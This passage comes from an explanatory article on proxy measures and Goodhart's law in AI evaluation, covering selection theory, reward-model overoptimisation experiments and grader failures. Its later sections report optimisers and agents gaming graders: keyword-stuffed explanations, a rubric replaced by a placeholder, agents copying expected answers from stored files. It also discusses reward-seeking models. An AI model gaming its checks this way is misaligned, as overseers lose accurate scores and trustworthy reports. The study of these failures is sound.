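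His remedy is to run A/B tests on a random sample of the accepted changes, which is representative of everything the rule accepts. These audits differ from the calibration audits of the previous section, which compare a grader's scores with more expensive labels. In the support example, the audited changes should raise resolutions by 0.38 points on average, and a clear shortfall would be a reason to stop accepting changes without experiments. The audit doesn't have to delay a release, because the team can keep a small share of users on the old version while everyone else gets the new one.

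Schultzberg simulated a team that considers 150 changes per period. In the seventh period, the relationship between the grader's score and real resolutions broke, and further gains in the score beyond 2 points began to reduce resolutions. Without audits, the team went on accepting about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them brought no benefit or did harm, three times the promised 10%. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests detected the break in only 1.7% of simulations. When the team audited 40% of the accepted changes, which took about eight extra experiments per period, it detected the break in 96% of simulations, after a median of 3.5 periods. Harmful releases after the break fell from 59 to 23 per simulation. A lower audit rate would also give representative evidence, but more slowly.

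### Replacing the users in an experiment

Some developers want a language model to play the users in the A/B test itself. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) works out when this can succeed. The model's predictions must satisfy Prentice's criterion, and their relationship to human behaviour must be the same in the new experiment as in the old ones. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* (August 2026) presents these results to product teams.

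The researchers tested the idea on the Upworthy archive by having GPT-4o mini predict how often a typical reader would click each headline. The effect estimated from the raw predictions was only 39% of the effect measured in people. After a linear correction fitted to human data, the estimate was still 3.8 standard errors away from the human effect, but two machine-learning methods, both more flexible, brought it within sampling error.

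This success is compatible with the correlation of 0.023 from the same archive. Persson and colleagues estimated an average effect over many headlines, while the decision rule requires identifying which particular changes help. The prompts also differed, since one was for predicted clicks and the other for clarity.

Random variation in the model's answers adds another error. In a simulation with deliberately noisy answers, a true effect of 0.30 came out as 0.02 when the researchers used one answer per simulated person, and as 0.28 when they averaged 200 answers per person.

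A team can check the method on past experiments. If the calibrated predictions miss the human results, the assumptions are false for those experiments, but a match does not show that they will hold for a new kind of change. Spotify concludes that experiments based on such predictions are valid "by assumption, not by design", and that the assumptions are least plausible for genuinely new products, where predictions would be most useful. Headlines are close to an ideal case because they are short texts of one kind with a simple outcome. Spotify still considers the predictions useful for discarding weak ideas before an experiment.

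Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, reports a less favourable result for whole web pages. Gemini 3 Flash looked at screenshots of both versions in 330 past A/B tests and predicted the winner. Its agreement with the actual results was barely better than chance (kappa 0.14), and a more expensive model did no better. The study comes from a company that sells such predictions, which makes its mostly negative findings more believable. It also tested 15 human experts, who agreed moderately with each other (kappa 0.53) but predicted the winning page no better than chance. An expert panel may be the right judge of whether a reply is sound, but its verdict is only a proxy for how users will respond.

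### When the outcome arrives too late

Sometimes a trial can't run long enough to measure the real outcome. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of nutrition research, where few people can keep to a prescribed diet long enough to show whether it prevents heart disease. Yin and colleagues discuss a trial of 4,733 people with diabetes that compared a strict blood-pressure target with a standard one. After a year, average systolic pressure was 119 in the strict-target group and 134 in the standard group, but the outcome of interest was death from heart disease over ten years.

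AI developers have the same difficulty with slow effects. Years of unearned agreement from an assistant might weaken a person's judgement. An A/B test that runs for a few weeks would not measure this, so its result would be another surrogate. By the time the long-term effect was clear, the developer would have replaced the assistant many times.

Researchers can predict a late outcome better by combining several early measures. A surrogate index is a model's prediction of the long-term outcome, based on these measures and what was known about each person beforehand. Margueritte and colleagues consider Prentice's criterion more plausible for a set of relevant measures than for any single one, since together they can cover more of the ways a treatment works. But a prediction can mislead if something else drives both the early measure and the outcome. For example, contented users may press thumbs-up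 often and also keep their subscriptions for years. A model would learn that pressing thumbs-up predicts staying subscribed, so a change that only prompted people to press the button would look valuable.

Surrogates also vary in how close they are to the outcome. Liu and colleagues study the change in kidney function after 18 months as a surrogate for the change after two years. Predicting the two-year change this way is much easier than using blood pressure to predict deaths a decade later.

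Waiting can also harm patients, because they go without a drug that may work. Regulators therefore accept some surrogates provisionally. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the cancer drug bevacizumab for breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth, and withdrew that approval when further trials did not show that patients lived longer. A developer can also accept a change provisionally if it keeps a random group of users on the old version long enough to measure the late outcome, and is prepared to reverse the change.

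## What does selecting by a proxy do to its agreement with the primary measure?

Most teams that have a grader end up using it to choose the best of several drafts, the best prompt out of fifty or the best training examples. The agreement with the primary measure that a team found beforehand describes the whole pool of candidates, and it no longer applies to the few the grader picks. Selection often still improves results after agreement has dropped, but it can also stop helping or do harm, depending mainly on the kind of errors the grader makes.

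### The gain from selection

Suppose the assistant in the running example has written 10,000 replies and the team wants to keep 100. The grader marks each reply for soundness on a ten-point scale. Its marks average 6, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 point, and the panel's marks would have the same average and spread. Both sets of marks follow a bell curve, and they correlate at 0.8. If the team keeps the replies with the highest grader marks, it can expect:

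gain on the primary measure = correlation × gain on the proxy

with both gains in standard deviations. The top 1% of a bell curve lies on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The 100 chosen replies would therefore average 8.67 from the grader and 6 + 0.8 × 2.67, or 8.13, from the panel. Animal breeders use a version of this rule. When they select for one trait, any genetically correlated trait shifts too, and they call that shift a correlated response.

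The panel's average for the chosen replies is half a point below the grader's, although the two averages were equal in the full pool. This is regression to the mean: a reply reaches the top partly because it is good and partly because the grader happened to overrate it, and the panel does not share that error. The shortfall appears whenever somebody selects by an imperfect measure, even one with no overall bias. A team should therefore not report the grader's marks for selected replies as their quality. It can move each mark a fifth of the way back to the average or, better, have the panel label some of the selected replies.

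### Why agreement falls among the winners

If the panel labelled all 100 winners, its marks would correlate with the grader's at only about 0.38. Statisticians call this drop range restriction, and for bell-shaped marks it follows a formula:

correlation among winners = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation in the full pool, and u is the proxy's standard deviation among the winners divided by its standard deviation in the pool. In the example u is 0.31, because the winners' grader marks lie in a narrow band above 8.3. The part of the panel's marks that the grader's marks don't predict varies as much among the winners as it did in the pool, so it accounts for most of the differences in the winners' panel marks.

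| Replies kept | Average grader mark | Average panel mark | Correlation among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.80 |
| Best 50% | 6.80 | 6.64 | 0.63 |
| Best 10% | 7.75 | 7.40 | 0.48 |
| Best 1% | 8.67 | 8.13 | 0.38 |
| Best 0.1% | 9.37 | 8.69 | 0.33 |

The correlation falls by more than half while the replies keep getting better. Whether selection helps depends on the slope, which is the predicted rise in the panel's score for each extra point from the grader. In this example the slope is 0.8 in every row, so narrowing the best 100 replies down to the best 10 would still raise the panel's average by 0.56 points. A slope of zero or below would be evidence that selection has stopped helping, but a low correlation among the selected outputs is not.

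El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when the proxy and the primary measure follow bell curves, the correlation between them among the top scorers falls to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If the correlation started at 0.8, it would still be about 0.2 among the billionth of replies that score highest on the proxy.

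Range restriction also affects validation studies, so the same grader will show a lower correlation with the primary measure on drafts from one good model than on a mix of drafts from good and bad models.

### Four ways in which selection fails

The example assumed the same straight-line relationship at every level of the grader's marks. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimisation weakens or destroys the relationship between a proxy and a goal.

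The mildest of the four mechanisms is regressional. This is the shortfall described above, which occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for error. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure. Averaging several marks per reply reduces the shortfall but does little about the other three.

The extremal mechanism operates when outputs with very high scores differ in kind from the ones on which people checked the proxy. Suppose that among ordinary replies of 100 to 400 words, the longer ones are more complete, and the grader has come to reward length. A search for the highest scores will then find replies of 2,000 words, where the extra length is padding. The rule that longer replies are better was roughly right over a limited range but too simple to hold outside it. In a second version, the relationship itself changes at some boundary, as when a reply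 is too long for the grader to read to the end. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes the same pattern in training, where high reward accompanies real quality early on, but superficial signs of quality dominate the score once outputs differ enough from the earlier ones.

The causal mechanism operates only when someone intervenes to change the proxy. Sound replies to business plans often mention a drawback, because an honest look at a plan usually finds one. A team that selects replies that mention a drawback will therefore get sounder replies on average. If the team instead instructs the assistant always to mention a drawback, the assistant can add a trivial one to a flattering reply, and mentioning one no longer indicates a sound reply. The crudest intervention is to change the measurement itself, such as by adopting a more lenient rubric, which raises every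 mark without changing the replies.

In the adversarial mechanism, someone other than the person selecting has a stake in the score. A supplier who knows that buyers choose models by a certain benchmark can pick the version of its model that scores best for reasons unrelated to what the buyers want. Choosing by the benchmark then favours the supplier. Buyers can also create the problem themselves by attaching a reward to the proxy. If the team paid contractors for each reply that the grader passed, some would soon learn which phrases help a reply pass. Campbell described this situation with school tests.

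These mechanisms often occur together, and categorizing them does not let researchers predict how much selection is safe. To try to predict this, researchers have used the mathematics of rare, large errors.

### When rare errors decide the outcome

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the size of the error increases. Under a bell curve, by contrast, very large errors practically never happen.

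Suppose a reward model gives every sound reply 3 points and every unsound reply 0, plus a random error that has nothing to do with soundness. As before, 65% of replies are sound. Consider three kinds of error, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

- **Bell curve.**
- **Exponential.** An upward error larger than x has a chance of ½ × e^(−1.41x).
- **Power law.** An upward error larger than x has a chance of 1 / (2(1 + x)³), which makes it heavy-tailed.

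The correlation between score and soundness is 0.82 in all three cases. The table shows what share of the kept replies are sound:

| Replies kept | Bell curve | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Best 50% | 99.2% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Best 10% | over 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Best 1% | over 99.9% | 99.2% | 93% |
| Best 0.1% | over 99.9% | 99.2% | 84% |
| Best 0.01% | over 99.9% | 99.2% | 76% |
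| Best one in a million | over 99.9% | 99.2% | 68% |

To score 10 or more, a sound reply needs an error of at least 7 points, and an unsound reply needs at least 10. Under the bell curve, the larger error is over a hundred billion times rarer, so almost every reply that scores this high is sound. Under the exponential curve, it is 70 times rarer, and this ratio stays the same as the threshold rises, so stricter selection doesn't change the share of sound replies. Under the power law, it is only 2.6 times rarer, and the three-point advantage of a sound reply matters less as the threshold rises, so the selected replies come to resemble the original pool.

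*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models selection as keeping everything whose proxy score is above a threshold, then raising the threshold. Its results assume that the proxy's error is independent of true quality. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of what remains returns to that of the unselected pool. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic, though it means only that selection no longer improves average quality. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

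El-Mhamdi and Hoang also find that, with power-law errors and a goal that has a maximum, the correlation between proxy and goal can become negative among the top scorers, so that the highest scorers are slightly worse candidates than the next highest. In one of their examples, the proxy and the goal correlate at above 0.9999 in the full pool, yet as selection gets stricter, the average goal value rises and then falls back to that of the unselected pool. They derive a rough rule for such errors: with a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about 49% of candidates may be counterproductive, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

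The true quality of the candidates can have a heavy tail too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if a few candidates are far better than the rest and the errors are less extreme, the proxy becomes an excellent guide to quality among the very highest scorers. This might apply to a search for a rare discovery, but it is less likely to apply to the soundness of chatbot replies, since each reply is either sound or not.

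A small human sample reveals little about the tails of the error distribution. In the power-law column, only about one in nine samples of 300 replies would contain an upward error of more than 10 points, yet such errors largely determine the results in the table's lower rows. Those rows don't apply to a team that picks the best of four or even 16 drafts, but the danger grows with the number of candidates, which can reach millions in a training run.

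Capping the score offers some protection. If the team in the example treated every score above 3 as a tie and chose among the ties at random, about 99% of its chosen replies would be sound, even with power-law errors. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic outcome they describe, but that a cap can do harm when extreme values reflect real outcomes. Capped rewards would, for example, give a trading program no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss.

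A more common safeguard in training is a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by KL divergence, which compares how likely the two models are to produce each output. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty is unreliable when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward at almost no penalty, without improving in true quality, by very rarely producing an output with an enormous error.

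The little evidence on whether real reward models have such errors is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings of text with each of two open reward models, and used one of the models to score another 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked close to a bell curve, and one was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings also found no rewards large enough to cause the catastrophic outcome. However, the reward models were small even for 2024, and the researchers could observe only the scores, not the errors. They inferred from the scores that the errors were probably light-tailed too.

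### When the errors depend on quality

Except for the result about the KL penalty, these theorems assume that the proxy's error is independent of the output's quality. Kwa and colleagues accept that this assumption seems to be false in practice, and it is implausible for a grader. A grader that mistakes flattery for warmth makes its largest errors on flattering replies, and a reply written to manipulate its reader would earn a high mark because of the same manipulation that makes it bad.

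The objection does not make the negative results less worrying. They show that selection can become useless even when the proxy's errors are independent of quality. If the errors depend on quality, the selected replies can even be worse on average than the pool. Independence rules this out because a better reply is then always at least as likely as a worse one to clear the threshold.

The objection is more serious for the reassuring results, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The grader makes no errors except on middling replies, those within one standard deviation of the average, where its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. It is unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors are never heavy-tailed. But almost all of the highest scores go to middling replies, because only they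 can receive a large boost from error. However strict the selection, the average quality of the selected replies never rises more than one standard deviation above the pool's. (The paper gives the limit as zero, which is too low, but its conclusion does not depend on the figure.) Strict selection would be more useful if the grader made these errors on every reply, because average quality would then keep rising.

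El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter. The grader's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so checking its bias and noise at each level would not reveal the problem. The error differs between levels only in how heavy its tail is, and the tail is heaviest for the worst candidates.

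They also simulate a recommender system whose suggestions gradually shift a user's tastes. The proxy estimates the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds but understates how strongly past content affects what the user wants. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy and the goal correlated at 0.8, as in the example of the 10,000 replies. The version with the highest proxy score reached only 986 on the goal, while the best version reached 56,539. The researchers do not consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that the candidate with the highest proxy score can fall far short of the best one even when the correlation is 0.8.

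Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and classify what can happen as selection gets ever stricter:

| Outcome | Correlation among those selected | Primary measure |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Goes to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum |
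| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The bell-curve selection of 100 replies is benign by these definitions. The power-law column above is weak because the share of sound replies ends at 65%, not zero. But the 2024 paper used "strong" to mean a negative correlation among the top scorers, and the power-law column would be strong by that definition.

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the outcome stays benign if goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, whatever the correlation between them. The counterexample with middling replies shows that this result does not extend to every light-tailed error, although they describe it as a result about light tails in general. In their heavy-tailed case, worse candidates tend to have larger errors, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.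 How errors depend on quality can therefore matter as much as how heavy their tail is.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on this work to argue that the strong outcome is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because the gap between what developers want and what they train for is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better one. Since nobody can calculate the breaking point in advance, the paper calls for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. The theorems support the claim about the breaking point, which depends on features of the error that developers rarely know, but they do not show that the strong outcome is the default. Showing that would require evidence about how errors depend on quality in real systems, and the paper mostly argues from the absence of a guarantee. Developers can still look for the breaking point by having people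 label outputs as selection becomes stricter.

Experiments on trained models have found that quality falls as a reward model's score rises, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appear to have light tails. Dependence between error and quality may also explain this. Kwa and colleagues suspect that outputs with a large error tend to have features that people dislike.

### Proxies that leave something out

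A proxy can also fail without random error, by omitting something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value, which cannot all increase forever because resources are limited. A machine optimizes a proxy that covers only some of these attributes and eventually reaches the highest possible proxy score.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values may add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. With an invented starting point and no values below zero, the system could move like this:

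| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system gives up a little diversity and well-being for a larger gain in revenue and engagement. Later the losses outweigh the gains, but the proxy still rises, so the system continues until it can't reduce diversity or well-being any further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could lower one of those attributes further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

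The lowest possible value might still be tolerable, so their main theorem adds two conditions. The first, compactness, means roughly that nobody can keep changing the world in any one direction without reaching an impossible or bad state. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, and a better optimisation method does not prevent this.

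The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming), accepts the first result but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for the second, partly because it is too weak. Suppose value is the sum of happiness and beauty, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that 2^happiness + 2^beauty is at most 20. Compactness holds, and a machine that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world began with 2 units of each, total value has risen from 4 to about 4.25. The theorem implies a bad result only if beauty can fall far enough, and here it cannot.

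In another respect, compactness is too strong, because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit. Neth points out that we can map the same values onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how the states rank. Compactness then no longer holds, but the machine still makes the same bad trade.

Neth proposes two simpler conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every best possible state, some omitted attribute is above its minimum. When this holds, maximising the proxy can never lead to the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is now above its minimum, and that every state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. When this holds, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. In the example, a world that begins with 3 units each of happiness and beauty meets Actual Balance, since its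 value would fall from 6 to 4.25, but a world that begins with 2 units of each does not.

This account is better because a team can apply it to its own case. Suppose the grader in the running example checks accuracy and politeness but not whether praise is earned. The team can ask whether an assistant with no independence of judgement would be worse than the present one, however accurate and polite it was. If so, Actual Balance holds, and unlimited optimisation for the grader's marks would do harm. But both versions of the argument concern the end of the process, not how soon the damage begins. Choosing among a few drafts can reduce an omitted quality to its minimum only if some of the drafts already have it at that level. An assistant with room for improvement may also become more accurate and less flattering at once, because trade-offs are forced only at the limit of what is feasible.

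Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can avoid the loss by revising the proxy as they go. If the proxy always covers the attributes that currently matter most, and the machine moves in small steps without wasting resources, each step raises true utility. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters, but they used a proxy because they could not. He suggests optimising until things get worse, then stopping to build a better proxy, which requires people to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. Even that can be difficult, because the harm may appear late or have another cause.

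## What have experiments found when AI systems are optimised against a proxy?

In the best-known experiments, the primary measure rises at first and later falls, while the proxy keeps rising. To find the turning point, researchers score the same outputs with both the proxy, which guides the optimisation, and the primary measure, which plays no part in it. They also need to measure how much optimisation has taken place.

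### Measuring how far a model has moved

The usual yardstick is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which describes how far a model's outputs have come to differ from those of the original model:

KL divergence = average of ln(new chance of an output / original chance of that output)

The average is taken over the new model's outputs and measured in nats. Suppose an assistant has two possible replies, one frank and one flattering, and gives each half the time. After training, it gives the frank reply 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. The figure would be the same if the assistant had moved to 90% flattery instead, because KL divergence measures how far the model has moved, not whether the change was good.

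Best-of-n selection also moves the outputs away from the original distribution. If there are no ties, the distance depends only on n:

KL divergence of best-of-n = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Four drafts give a distance of 0.64 nats, 1,000 give 5.9 and 60,000 give 10. The distance grows slowly because each additional nat requires almost three times as many drafts.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) instead. This reference model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model against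 each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the reference model.

The reference score rose and then fell as the language model moved further from its starting point. The later stage, in which a rising proxy score goes with a falling primary measure, is called overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the reference score:

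best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's faults lower it later. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 drafts, and it predicted the results well when they tested it with up to 60,000.

The table applies the best-of-n formula with invented values. Both proxies have an α of 1, but β is 0.25 for the weaker proxy and 0.15 for the stronger one.

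| Drafts per prompt | KL divergence | Reference gain, weaker proxy | Reference gain, stronger proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.66 |

With the weaker proxy, drafting 60,000 replies would work about as well as drafting four. The stronger proxy is still improving results at 60,000 drafts, though the last step adds little.

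In the experiment, larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, so β determined where the decline began. By the formula, the peak is at a KL divergence of e^(2(α/β − 1)). If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20.1 and raises the maximum gain from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

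A larger language model did not overoptimise sooner than a smaller one. The researchers compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better replies and gained less from optimisation, but its reference score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and reference scores was about the same.

Researchers cannot use KL divergence to compare one method of optimisation with another. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same gain, partly because a model can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the reference score. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted the reference score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Penalising KL divergence during training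 did not measurably improve the reference score at a given KL divergence. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They attribute the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which optimisation produces outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. Independent, normally distributed errors alone would reduce the gain but not reverse it.

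The reference was a reward model too, so the experiment could not detect faults that the reference shared with the proxies. If both gave high scores to confident but wrong replies, the experiment would count such replies as an improvement. The decline might begin earlier if people were the reference. The systems were also too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and the researchers caution that their curves may not hold for systems that can.

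### How much optimisation the labels can support

A reward model trained on few comparisons should be easier to overoptimise than one trained on many. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw this pattern but found no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons, then roughly:

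greatest possible gain ∝ √(the smaller of K and ln M)

They derive it from a simple model in which the quality of replies follows a bell curve. Two separate limits apply:

- **Distance.** However much a developer knows about the replies, a model that moves by K nats can raise average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations.
- **Information.** M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and in this model they reveal nothing about the quality of any other reply. The most a developer can do is to find the best of the replies that appear in the comparisons and suit the prompt. The best of m draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly with m.

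To test the second limit, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the reference. It judged 300 pairs of replies to each of 1,000 real user prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average reference score its chosen replies reached at any number of replies to choose from.

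For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(ln M). For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted best throughout. These results are strong evidence that peak gain grows very slowly with M, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

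Under the formula, adding labels soon brings little benefit. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only 40%, and then doubling M adds less than 3%. The experiment increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, from two in the smallest set to 1,000 in the largest, so some of the gain may have come from the greater variety of prompts.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Setting K lower gives up possible gains, and setting it higher risks overoptimisation. Under this rule, doubling the number of comparisons justifies only 0.69 more nats, or about twice as many drafts in best-of-n. Even this is uncertain because their upper and lower bounds differ, and the lower bound, which depends on √M, would allow only about 1.4 times as many drafts. A team also can't use the rule to decide where to stop,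 because nobody knows what share of its comparisons is relevant to a new prompt. The researchers found each peak from the reference score, but a team would have to find its own with human labels.

Like the earlier study, this one had no human judges. It reweighted existing replies to imitate an ideal version of reinforcement learning, rather than running reinforcement learning itself. This gave nearly the same results as best-of-n.

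### Choosing among outputs with a grader

A proxy can also work poorly under much milder selection. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a grader choose the best of four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from Arena. The grader's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but choosing by those scores achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

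Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts tend to get better replies than others, and a grader that detects this will correlate with the labels even if it cannot tell four replies to the same prompt apart. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The grader also gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs it could have compared, which left many choices to chance.

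In a separate test with two replies per prompt, Landesberg asked the grader to compare the replies directly, and the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 21% to 61%. A team that plans to use its grader for selection should therefore measure agreement among replies to the same prompt, using the same grading format it will use for selection.

Direct comparison did not help in a harder setting. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, studied a system that converts pictures of tables into HTML, the code behind web pages. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote a first version, and a grader gave it a score from 0 to 100 and a list of errors. The model then revised its work, and the cycle repeated until there were eight versions. Neither the model nor the grader was given the correct table. Afterwards, a fixed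 program compared every version with the correct table and scored the match from 0 to 1.

The table shows how far the average match would change from that of the first version if a team chose among the eight in different ways:

| Version chosen | 476 financial tables | 272 tables from other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Highest grader score, ties broken at random | −0.014 | +0.006 |
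| Highest grader score, earliest version if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Best by the correct answer | +0.019 | +0.026 |

Revision produced better versions, but the grader seldom identified them. On the financial tables, always keeping the first version would have worked better. The grader gave equal scores to 49% of differing pairs of financial tables and 38% of those in the other set. Choosing the earliest of the tied versions beat random choice on both sets, but on the financial tables this was largely because quality declined with each revision. Neither finer-grained scores from other developers' models nor direct comparison solved the problem.

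The grader's criteria for a good table also differed from the answer key's. In one example, the first version put a section label in an ordinary cell, as in the answer key. The grader marked this as an error, and the model turned the label into a heading across the full width of the table. Kim did not ask people which layout they preferred, so some of the losses may reflect the answer key's conventions. The comparison program is also a proxy, though an independent one.

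On 99 financial tables that Kim ran both ways, average quality fell by the same amount when the model received only a general instruction to improve its work, so bad advice was not the main cause of the decline. Repeated rewriting damaged tables that were already nearly right, and the grader's scores were too unreliable to undo the damage.

### Rewriting instructions to raise a score

An optimiser can also improve a score by changing a system's instructions, without any training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops in which one model repeatedly rewrites an agent's prompt and a grader's scores help decide which version to keep. Most of this work was on agents that review contracts.

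In one optimisation loop, the grader checked whether the agent's reasons for flagging a clause matched a human reviewer's. The grader responded strongly to certain terms, so the optimiser had the agent begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change.

Some of the other failures had nothing to do with the grader's taste:

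- An optimiser replaced a grader's whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader then returned text that the scoring software could not read, and the software silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. This was closer to the reference scores than the original grader had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the empty rubric won.
- Agents with access to stored files found the expected answers there and copied them. They passed all 47 cases in one test set, while the same agent without access to the files passed 68%.
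- A software fault reversed a human label, so that an agent lost marks for correctly noticing missing tax clauses. The optimiser responded by deleting the tax rules from its instructions.

If a team had used these scores only for measurement, each fault would have given it a wrong number. But the optimiser also kept whatever change the fault rewarded, such as deleting correct rules. This is one engineer's account of systems with between 9 and 100 test cases each, usually run once, so it helps explain how such failures happen but is little evidence of how often they do.

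Hiding some test cases from the optimiser can expose overfitting to the visible cases, but not exploitation of the grader. In Wahi's largest test set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. Wahi regards this as good evidence of real improvement, but the hidden-case gain amounts to only two cases. The same kind of grader also scored both groups, so a passage full of favoured terms would have raised the score on hidden cases too. The same weakness affects any system that chooses its outputs with a metric and then reports its results on that metric, such as a translation program that drafts many translations and keeps the one with the highest score.

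### Models that learn what the grader rewards

In these cases, the optimiser found the proxy's faults by trial and error. A capable model may also predict what its grader will reward and act on that prediction, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is difficult to detect because the model behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

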